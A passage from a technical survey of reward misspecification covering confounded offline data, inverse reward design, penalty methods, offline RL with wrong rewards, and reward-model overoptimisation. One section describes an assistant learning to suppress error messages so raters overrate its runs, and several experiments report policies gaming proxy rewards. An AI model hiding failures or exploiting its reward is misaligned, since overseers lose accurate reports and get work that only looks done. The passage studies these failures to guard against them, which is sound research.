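Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. As the table above shows, if designers assume that people are noisy in a known way, they can rule out the odd pairs, and only shaping, unreachable situations and the division among outcomes remain open.

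The convenient assumption that people in the four-action log are noisy in the standard way may be false. It implies that each action's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its share, up to an additive constant. Setting C's reward to 0 and B's to its correct value of 0.8 gives A an inferred reward of 0.89, because people take A most often. But A's intended reward is 0.5, and people may take it out of habit, which the formula does not include. A system that maximised the inferred reward would always take A and earn 0.5, less than the logging policy's 0.612.

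A weaker assumption, that people seldom take the worst actions, works better in this case. It casts doubt on C without ranking A and B, and the specified reward ranks B first. Restricting a policy to common actions implicitly relies on this assumption, which fails where bad practice is common.

### Causes that the records leave out

Even if the log records the intended reward for every case, it can misrepresent what an action does. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. A drug raises their chance of recovery from 20% to 40%, and the other patients' chance from 80% to 90%. Doctors know who is severely ill and give the drug to 90% of those patients and 10% of the others, but the log does not record severity.

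| | Recovery rate in the log | Recovery rate if all patients were treated this way |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 45% | 65% |
| No drug | 74% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups but appears harmful, because doctors give it mostly to patients who are likely to do badly. A system that maximised the recorded recovery rate would stop prescribing it, and recovery would fall from 59.5% under the doctors to 50%. More records would only make the wrong figures more precise. Pessimism about rarely tried options would not help either, since each option accounts for half the log.

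*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. The log gives P(recovery | drug), the recovery rate among patients who received the drug, but choosing a policy requires P(recovery | do(drug)), the recovery rate if the hospital gives the drug regardless of severity. Severity is an *unobserved confounder*, an unrecorded cause of both action and outcome. A confounder can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an example from *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016), wealthy patients always take a treatment because they can afford it, and they are healthier anyway.

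The log still puts limits on the answer. Half the patients did not receive the drug, and the log does not show how they would have fared with it. If none of them would have recovered, the drug's overall rate would be 0.5 × 45% = 22.5%, and if all of them would have, it would be 72.5%. The same calculation gives between 37% and 87% for no drug. Both ranges contain the correct figure, but they overlap, so they do not show which option is better. (Records can also lack outcomes altogether for some decisions, as when a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.)

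*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the upper limits to guide later learning. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of a multi-step task. For the share of cases in which the recorded person took a given action, it uses the observed rewards and next states. For the rest, it assumes the highest possible reward and the best possible next state. This gives an upper limit on the value of each state, which serves as Φ in potential-based shaping.

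The example is a walking robot that can be stable or unstable. The right step size depends on a disturbance that the demonstrators sense but that is missing from the log. The table gives the value of each state at the start of the hallway.

| Source of the estimate | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value for a robot that cannot sense the disturbance | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Records of a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
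| Records of an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Upper limits from both sets of records | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The competent demonstrator's records make stability look worthless, and the incompetent demonstrator's records make it look harmful. The upper limits are much too high, but they correctly favour stability by half a point. In general, upper limits are not guaranteed to rank states in the right order. The shaping makes such errors less serious, because even a poor Φ leaves the best policy unchanged and the robot goes on to learn by acting.

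Li and colleagues also tested the method in simulated grids where wind could blow a traveller into lava. Some records came from a traveller who took a dangerous route only when the air was still, but the log did not include the wind. Shaping based directly on the recorded values kept steering the learner, which could not sense wind, towards that route. The learner found the safe route much sooner when shaping used the upper limits instead. In a grid without lava, the method did about as well as the other forms of shaping.

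### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who compare the work of AI systems may also lack information, since an assistant might run commands or read websites that they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) assumes that raters form a belief, from what they can see, about what probably happened, and choose according to the average return under that belief. Standard RLHF (and DPO, by the same argument) treats these choices as if the raters had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns only how good each run looks to them.

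In their main example, an assistant tries to install software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 1, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −1.5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant did not try. The rater therefore gives the empty log an expected value of −0.3.

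| Assistant's policy | How good it looks | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.48 | 0 |
| Do not try | −0.30 | 0 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors. It would favour showing them only if the rater thought more than two thirds of empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which each run always produces the same observations. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

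apparent value = actual value + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose none of the policies that look best to raters is actually the best. Switching from the best policy to one that looks best then raises the apparent value and lowers the actual value, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. Either raters overestimate the policy more (E⁺ rises), which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or they underestimate it less (E⁻ falls) while the actual value drops, which they call *overjustification*. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it prints a long report on every successful step because the rater would otherwise doubt that it had done the work, even though the rater would rather not have the report.

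Designers could try to correct the ratings by modelling what raters see and believe. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the intended return up to a constant, and sometimes does not. For example, a successful installation looks the same to a rater whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the ratings determine only the average of their values. A value of 1 in both cases fits the ratings, but so does a value of −9 without suppression and 11 with it, which would make suppressing errors the best policy. Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one affects what the system should do.

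A 2024 paper tested the correction in four small simulated cases, using the raters' exact beliefs. Standard training found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, though the paper attributes one of these successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are harder to describe and differ between people. If the corrected ratings determine the return, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in it. That result does not cover cases like the hidden errors, where the ratings do not determine the return.

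### Data that narrow the possibilities

The remedy depends on which information is missing. In the surgical example, decisions from the second hospital would help. If surgeons are noisy in a known way, their choices reveal that operating averages 0.5 in the first hospital and −1.5 in the second, relative to not operating. With x for success and y for failure,

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.5 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −1.5,

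and the only solution is x = 1 and y = −4. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each settles something that the other leaves open. Within a single environment, most sources have similar gaps, which makes varied environments more useful than further kinds of data from the same place. No number of hospitals would show whether the surgeons are pursuing their goals or systematically failing to.

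When a cause is unrecorded, designers need to run an experiment or start recording the cause. If the hospital gave the drug to a random 200 of 400 patients, the expected difference in recovery rates would be 15 percentage points in the drug's favour, with a standard error of about 5. That would probably show that the drug works, which a million ordinary records could not do.

An experiment can reveal more if it also records what people would have chosen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines, where unrecorded factors influence both the gambler's choice and the chance of winning. Gamblers win 15% of the time on the machine they choose, but 30% of the time when machines are assigned at random. Since half of the random assignments match the gambler's own choice, gamblers sent to the other machine must win 45% of the time.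 The best policy is therefore to ask which machine a gambler prefers and assign the other one. Finding the 45% rate requires an experiment because logged data only cover gamblers playing the machine they prefer.

Measuring the intended outcome directly is the most reliable way to show that a specified reward is wrong. It does not depend on a theory of how people plan, and inspecting the actual installation can reveal what raters missed. But it solves only that problem. Even if the hospital in the drug example contacted every patient a year later and learned how each had fared, the drug would still look worse than it is.

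### The specified reward as evidence about intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, look for information in the specified reward itself. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. The method treats the reward as evidence of what they wanted in those situations and remains uncertain about the rest. If the designers wanted r\* and had environment M in mind, the probability that they would write r̃ is

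P(r̃ | r\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[r\*(ξ)]),

where ξ is a run of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M, and β reflects how good the designers are at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(r\* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r\*) × exp(β E[r\*(ξ)]) / Z(r\*).

P(r\*) is the *prior*, the probability of each intended reward before anyone sees r̃. Z(r\*) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designers could have written. Without it, an intended reward that gave every run a high value would seem more probable for that reason alone.

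Their example is a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass and later encounters lava, which its designer never considered. Suppose that in training, a path around the grass takes 6 steps and a path across it takes 4 steps, including 3 on grass. Each step has a reward of −1. The designer either dislikes grass, which adds −2 per grass square, or does not mind it. The specified reward sends the robot around. If β = 1 and the only alternative reward would have sent it across, the designer chooses the specified reward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.98 if they dislike grass and 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 if they do not. Starting from even odds, the robot should assign 89% probability to the designer disliking grass.

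The same calculation leaves the prior probabilities about lava unchanged, because the specified reward produces the same training behaviour whatever the designer thinks of lava. Suppose the prior gives a 1% chance that crossing a square of lava carries an extra penalty of 100, and otherwise treats lava as harmless. A route with one square of lava takes 3 steps and a dirt route takes 6, with a penalty of 1 per step. The lava route has an average penalty of 3 + 0.01 × 100 = 4, so a robot that minimises the average penalty crosses the lava. It would take the dirt route if the prior chance were above 3%.

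Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of a set of rewards drawn from the updated probabilities. In simulations in 2017, robots using this approach entered lava less often than robots that took the specified reward literally. The approach did less well when the robot saw the terrain through a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The same caution would also keep a robot away from something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case will not protect the robot if the prior leaves out the possibility that lava is harmful. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise leaves the set of possible rewards open but requires a prior over it.

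Designers can supply more evidence by writing rewards for more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has them write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards, treating each as an observation of the one the designer intends. For example, a reward written for a map with lava would show how the designer values lava.

The method also depends on knowing which situations the designers checked. In the four-action example, suppose the prior gives even odds that C is worth 0 or 1, with A worth 0.5 and B worth 0.8. If the designers had only A and B in mind, their specified reward leaves those odds unchanged, and a cautious system would avoid C. But if the system assumes they checked its behaviour with C available, it will infer that C is probably good, because the specified reward makes it always take C and competent designers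 would have corrected that if C were bad. With β = 5, and if the designers could have chosen other rewards that led to A or B, the probability that C is worth 1 rises to 98%. A log of actions and outcomes does not show what the designers checked, so someone has to record it when the reward is written.

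## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In a simulator, researchers can train a policy on the specified reward and then score it on the intended reward, which they write as a formula and keep out of training.

One limit of this method is that researchers often also use the intended reward to choose an algorithm's settings, which designers couldn't do if they had no way to measure it. The policies that produce simulated logs usually use the same state that the logs record, so the experiments leave out unrecorded causes, such as the severity of illness in the drug example. The formula for the intended reward may also omit something people care about. If it ignores comfort, for example, researchers can see in simulation that a treatment lets a patient's blood sugar drift, but not that the patient finds the treatment unbearable.

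### Stronger optimisers and misleading cues

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage when their reward is misspecified. They built four simulated tasks with misspecified rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the specified reward and lower on the intended one. In some cases the intended reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched strategies. A reward that looks safe in tests with a weak agent may therefore fail with a stronger one. The agents could interact with the simulators freely, so limited historical data did not cause these failures.

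*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) reports that policies often did badly even when trained on reward models that predicted held-out comparisons with very little error. The reward models had learned cues that correlated with good behaviour in the data but did not make it good. Irrelevant features, noisy judgements and missing information about the state all made this worse. Optimisation then moved the policy into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high and the intended reward was low.

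Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so a misleading cue predicts the preferred behaviour equally well in both. More comparisons from that source may not expose it. Designers would need comparisons in which the cue does not accompany good behaviour, and they are likely to find them by examining what an optimised policy does.

### Penalties tested on five tasks

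In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues used three of Pan and colleagues' tasks to test penalties for departing from a base policy. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars in the traffic task from the first section learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average speed, the specified reward, but left the cars behind them standing still. In the pandemic task, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the specified reward omits the political downsides of some decisions. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the specified reward gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patients' health.

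The other two tasks used a small gridworld and a language model. In the gridworld, a robot had to water tomatoes but earned extra specified reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared watered. For the language model, a small reward model supplied the specified reward and a larger one stood in for the intended reward.

In all five tasks, the specified reward correlated with the intended one under the base policy, so it met Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy. The table shows the median intended reward across five training runs. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

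| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

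In every task, optimising without a penalty was worse than keeping the base policy. In the glucose task, where small changes in dose add up, the best penalty on action probabilities only brought the result back to about the base policy's level. The best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the intended reward.

The gain was much smaller in the pandemic task, where the best occupancy penalty achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. In the gridworld, the penalised policy did better than one trained on the intended reward, so that training had evidently not found the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model on its intended reward, a larger reward model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model as well.

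The χ² penalty usually did at least as well as the KL penalty, but the −10.24 in the pandemic task came from a KL penalty. Results also depended on whether the penalty compared states alone or states together with actions. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, barely better than the base policy, while one on states and actions reached −1.15. In the pandemic task, penalties on states alone did better.

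The results for each penalty use the weight that gave the highest intended reward. Occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of weights than action penalties, so a rough guess at the weight would be less risky with them. In many training runs of the 2026 gridworld tests described in the section on penalties, however, no weight ranked the policies correctly.

All this training was online, so the policies could gather as much new experience from the simulator as they needed. Laidlaw and colleagues left offline learning to future work, so these results do not show how well an occupancy penalty performs when the only data is a fixed log.

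### Zero, random and negated rewards

In the 2023 study that introduced the survival instinct, Li and colleagues used ordinary offline algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on fixed logs, often with plainly wrong rewards. To create the wrong rewards, they replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They then measured the agents' performance on the intended reward.

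Fifteen of the logs come from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and involve three simulated robots. Hopper has one leg, walker2d has two, and halfcheetah resembles the front and back legs of a running animal. The intended reward is mostly for moving forward quickly, with a small deduction for effort. Hopper and walker2d also earn a bonus for every step they stay upright, and their attempts end if they fall. A halfcheetah attempt always lasts 1,000 steps.

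Each robot has five logs. Three of them each record a single policy, which is either random, expert, or "medium" (about a third as good as the expert). The "medium-replay" log contains everything a learning agent did while training up to the medium level, and the "medium-expert" log contains equal amounts of medium and expert data. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

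The table gives results for ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), a provably pessimistic algorithm. Each score for a trained policy is an average over ten training runs.

| Log | Logging policy | Imitation | Correct reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
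| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper log, ATAC did better with each of the three wrong rewards than with the correct one, and much better than imitation. The score of a record in this log is almost proportional to its length, because a hopper that stays up longer also travels further. A policy trained to stay within the records therefore learns to hop well. The logging policy stayed up for 457 steps on average, while ATAC stayed up for at least 997 of the 1,000 steps with the wrong rewards and 808 with the correct one.

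However, a policy can keep the robot upright and still perform far worse than an expert. On the random hopper log, ATAC kept the robot up for 959 steps with negated rewards and scored 30.5. With the correct rewards, it kept the robot up for only 79 steps and scored 5.6.

Wrong rewards made almost no difference to ATAC on the expert logs, as the theorem predicts when good behaviour is the only way to stay within the logs. They did more harm on the medium-replay logs, which contain many ways of staying upright. Negating the rewards lowered scores by 53 points on hopper and 43 on walker2d. The resulting policies still scored far above the policies that generated the logs, so the logs gave some protection.

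Halfcheetah episodes never end early, so their length carries no information about quality. On the medium log, training with wrong rewards scored roughly the same as imitation. On the medium-expert log, it scored worse than the logging policy, so simply copying the log would have worked better. Negated rewards lowered the score there to 41.0, about the same as the medium policy, even though half the records came from an expert.

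Li and colleagues use these runs to estimate the strength of each log's positive bias:

estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest return from the three wrong rewards)

The estimate is infinite if even the lowest return equals or exceeds the best one. If 100 is the best score, the estimate is about 12 for the medium hopper log and 1.7 for the medium-expert halfcheetah log. Li and colleagues recommend this check for benchmarks in general, because an algorithm can score well on some of these logs without learning anything from the rewards.

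Li and colleagues used the intended reward to choose the settings behind nearly all these scores. For each log and each kind of label, they tried up to four settings, with two training runs for each, and then trained ten new agents with the best one. The value chosen for ATAC's pessimism parameter ranged from 0.1 to 100. In one case, another algorithm averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs and 58.8 in the final ones. The results show that the algorithms could learn good policies despite the wrong labels, but designers who had only those labels could not have chosen the settings this way.

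### Differences between algorithms and the effect of deleting falls

ATAC and a related algorithm, PSPI, evaluate a policy using an unfavourable estimate of its value that still fits the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions not in the log. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) has no explicit pessimism but stays close to logged actions. The fifth algorithm, the decision transformer, learns to predict the next action in records with a given return. At test time, it receives a high return as its target.

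PSPI's results were broadly similar to ATAC's, while the decision transformer's scores changed little with the reward labels. On the medium hopper log, the decision transformer scored between 62.4 and 63.5 with every reward, correct or not. Its scores also varied the least of any method's on halfcheetah's medium-expert log, ranging from 78.3 to 81.1. Since it doesn't explicitly maximise the reward, it has less opportunity to exploit a wrong one.

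CQL appeared the most fragile. On the medium walker2d log, its score fell from 81.4 with the correct reward to 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random rewards and 14.5 with negated rewards. But in the wrong-reward runs on hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the terminal transitions, the steps where the robot falls. Without this deletion, a robot could stay within the records by falling over, because offline algorithms treat the end of a record as a state that lasts forever.

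To separate the effects of the two changes, Li and colleagues also trained on the correct reward with the falls deleted. CQL then scored 2.1 on the medium walker2d log, about the same as with zero rewards, so deleting the falls was enough to cause the collapse. On the expert hopper log, IQL's score dropped from 110.3 with the original log to 24.3 with correct rewards and no falls, which was lower than with any of the wrong rewards. They suggest that these algorithms train less stably when no records have marked endings.

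ATAC was much less sensitive to deleting the falls, scoring 84.8 on the original medium hopper log and 88.1 without them. On the random hopper log, though, deleting the falls raised its score with the correct reward from 5.6 to 18.8, so part of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from the deletion.

The deletion also gave the algorithms information about the intended objective, namely that falling was bad, so in these runs they learned from the log with some guidance.

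### Robot arms that reach a goal

In tasks with a goal, a good record is often shorter than a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. For each task they collected 110 records, ten from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. Failed attempts ended after 500 steps. They tested the trained policies on goals that were not in the records.

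The random and negated rewards were never below zero in these tasks, so a failed attempt that lasted 500 steps generally earned more than a quick success. An algorithm that simply maximised these rewards would learn to prolong the episode instead of completing the task. ATAC and PSPI nevertheless did about as well as imitation or better in most tasks.

| Success rate of ATAC | Imitation | Correct reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
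|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 58% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Reaching a point | 59% | 86% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Opening a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 41% | 69% |

On the drawer task, as on several others, imitation beat ATAC even when ATAC had the correct reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to possible overfitting or the difficulty of planning over many steps. Wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score further.

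The original Meta-World environment does not stop when the arm reaches its goal, so every record lasts 500 steps and staying close to the logged data favours no particular outcome. Li and colleagues changed it to end an attempt when the arm succeeds and to mark the final state, so these results also depend on information about which outcome people wanted.

### Deleting unsafe records

A third set of experiments tested whether removing unsafe behaviour from a log is enough to make the learned policy safe. Li and colleagues used 16 logs from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point or car has to press buttons, push objects or reach goals without incurring safety costs. They deleted every step that had a safety cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The rewards in the remaining steps were correct.

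ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which could use the unsafe records and was given the cost limit, stayed within it on 7. Simply deleting the unsafe records was therefore competitive, although Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and did only three training runs per task.

On all four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that it is hard to learn a safe policy from these logs, since the specialised algorithms also did poorly on them. Deleting the unsafe steps does not guarantee that a policy exists that stays within the remaining records, or that the algorithm will find it.

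### Correcting a reward with expert records

Designers can use a few records of expert behaviour to correct the reward. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) propose *Reward Gap Minimisation* (RGM), which does this using a large log with rewards that may be wrong and a small set of expert records, without new interaction with the environment.

The method first trains a classifier to distinguish expert records from the rest of the log. Let h be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the log, when both sources are equally likely. Then 1/h − 1 estimates the ratio of the pair's frequency among experts to its frequency in the log. If h is 0.2, the pair is four times as common among experts as in the log, and if h is 0.8, it is a quarter as common.

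RGM next adds a correction Δr, which a neural network learns, to the recorded reward. It looks for the policy with the highest corrected return, minus a penalty for departing from the log's occupancy measure:

maximise J_corrected(π) − α D(μ ‖ μ_log)

Here D is a divergence such as KL or χ², and α sets the strength of the penalty. The designers cannot run this policy to see where it goes, but they don't have to. The problem has an equivalent form that only requires fitting a value function V to the logged steps. With a KL penalty, the solution gives each logged step a weight proportional to

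exp((corrected reward + γV(s′) − V(s)) / α).

A step gets a high weight if its reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the state it started from. The weights show how often the new policy would visit each part of the log.

The method then adjusts the correction so that these visits look more like the expert's. It alternates between this adjustment and refitting V, and the correction's learning rate is a thousand times smaller than V's. At the same time, it learns a policy by imitating the log, weighting each step by its weight.

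In the four-action example, with α at 0.1 and the original specified reward, the penalised policy takes A 12% of the time, B 58% and C 30%. Its intended reward is 0.52, below the logging policy's 0.612, because it takes the worthless C too often. If the expert records contain only B, the correction raises B's specified reward relative to the others. An increase of 0.3 is enough to make the policy take B 97% of the time, which brings its intended reward to 0.78. But if the expert had taken A out of habit, the correction would raise A's specified reward instead, and the resulting policy would have a lower intended reward than the logging policy.

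### What the correction achieved

*Mind the Gap* tested RGM on 12 D4RL logs, using one expert record of 1,000 steps for each robot. A random half of the rewards had the wrong sign in one condition, and all of them did in another. The table gives average scores over the 12 logs.

| Method | Correct rewards | Half negated | All negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
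| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
| Imitation of the log | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |

RGM lost about 2 points when half the rewards had the wrong sign, while CQL lost 25. Because the signs were random, the average reward for any state and action was zero. Although the paper calls these rewards partially correct, they are closer to noise than to the plausible but mistaken rewards a designer might write.

When every reward was negated, RGM scored well above the other reward-based methods but only 2.4 points above imitation, which ignores rewards. On the medium walker2d log, RGM scored 38.4, compared with 75.3 for imitation. It also did worse than CQL and IQL when the rewards were correct, so its protection is most useful to designers who don't know how bad their reward is.

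In a grid experiment, the specified reward correctly penalised squares with fire but also penalised harmless squares on the expert's route. RGM's correction removed the false penalties on the route and kept the true ones elsewhere. A single expert record gives no direct information about most of the grid, so the imperfect reward was still useful where the expert had not been.

RGM also helped a little when rewards were correct but sparse. In two mazes where a simulated ant received a reward only at the goal, RGM succeeded 13.7% and 3.3% of the time, while imitation, CQL and IQL never succeeded. For these mazes, RGM was given 30 successful records, which the researchers produced by training another agent on a denser reward. The D4RL expert records also came from an agent trained on the intended reward. Outside a simulator, designers would have to get such records from people whose judgement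 they trust, and *Mind the Gap* acknowledges that the records may be hard to obtain.

More expert records can help considerably. In separate tests, the average score rose from 51.4 with ten records to 70.6 with eighty. Most of the gain came from the random logs, which contained little good behaviour.

The two 2023 studies report different effects of negated rewards on ordinary offline methods. On the medium hopper log, CQL scored 11.2 in *Mind the Gap* and 89.0 in Li and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels. IQL scored 35.5 and 63.0, respectively. This may be because Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the log, a step *Mind the Gap* doesn't mention. Hopper normally earns 1 for each step it stays upright, so after negation it loses 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this term alone totals −100 if the robot stays up forever and about −1 if it falls at once. If the log contains falls,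 a negated reward therefore teaches the robot to fall. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings separately for negated rewards, which could explain some of the gap. Neither paper tests which difference mattered more.

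## Experiments with language models

Researchers can write a formula for success in a simulated control task but not for the quality of an answer to an open question, and human judgements are expensive. Experiments with language models therefore use a substitute measure of success, which the researchers treat as if it were the intended reward.

### Stand-ins for the intended reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a design that many later experiments follow. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and used the gold model to score the results.

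In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In other experiments, a strong language model acts as the judge.

All these stand-ins can be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit their larger reward model too, and a check on the final answer misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If the stand-in and the specified reward share a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, the experiment can't detect it, because exploiting it raises both scores.

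The gold-model design also leaves out misspecification in the strict sense. The small reward model learns from the gold model's own preferences, so more labels generally bring the two closer. The small model's errors come from too few comparisons, comparisons of the wrong responses, or too small a network. If human annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones, collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove the resulting error.

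### The overoptimisation curves

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, follows these curves:

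- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The researchers fit a and b separately for each method and reward model. The term with a describes the early gain, and the term with b describes how the reward model's errors reduce it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best n is about 147, and the gain lasts until n reaches about 24 million. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

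Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so the same KL limit restricts the two methods to different degrees. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared their gold scores at equal specified rewards.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, with an effect similar to early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. The result suggests that a KL penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves, rather than improving its responses at a given distance.

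Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence that capability is harmless, because they tested only two sizes. In Pan and colleagues' control tasks, more capable agents often did more damage.

They also prove that independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors that depend on the response's quality or the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

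### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, so the models lacked information rather than training steps. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

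Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a response suits a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, a policy within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can gain at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

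The proof combines two limits. First, a policy that stays close to one that ignores rewards can't often choose responses with extreme rewards, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at best choose the one with the highest reward among those 2pM.

If every response suits every prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 5.4, only 38% more. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM), so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

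The experiments tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Each of 1,000 prompts had 600 sampled responses, which were compared in 300 separate pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons in total. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. This fit is surprising because the theory treats all responses as unrelated, whereas a neural reward model can generalise from one response to another.

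These comparisons also come from the reward that the researchers measure. If the annotators' reward and the intended reward were instead jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the intended reward would rise by only half as many standard deviations as the annotators' reward, however many comparisons the researchers used.

### Choosing how hard to select

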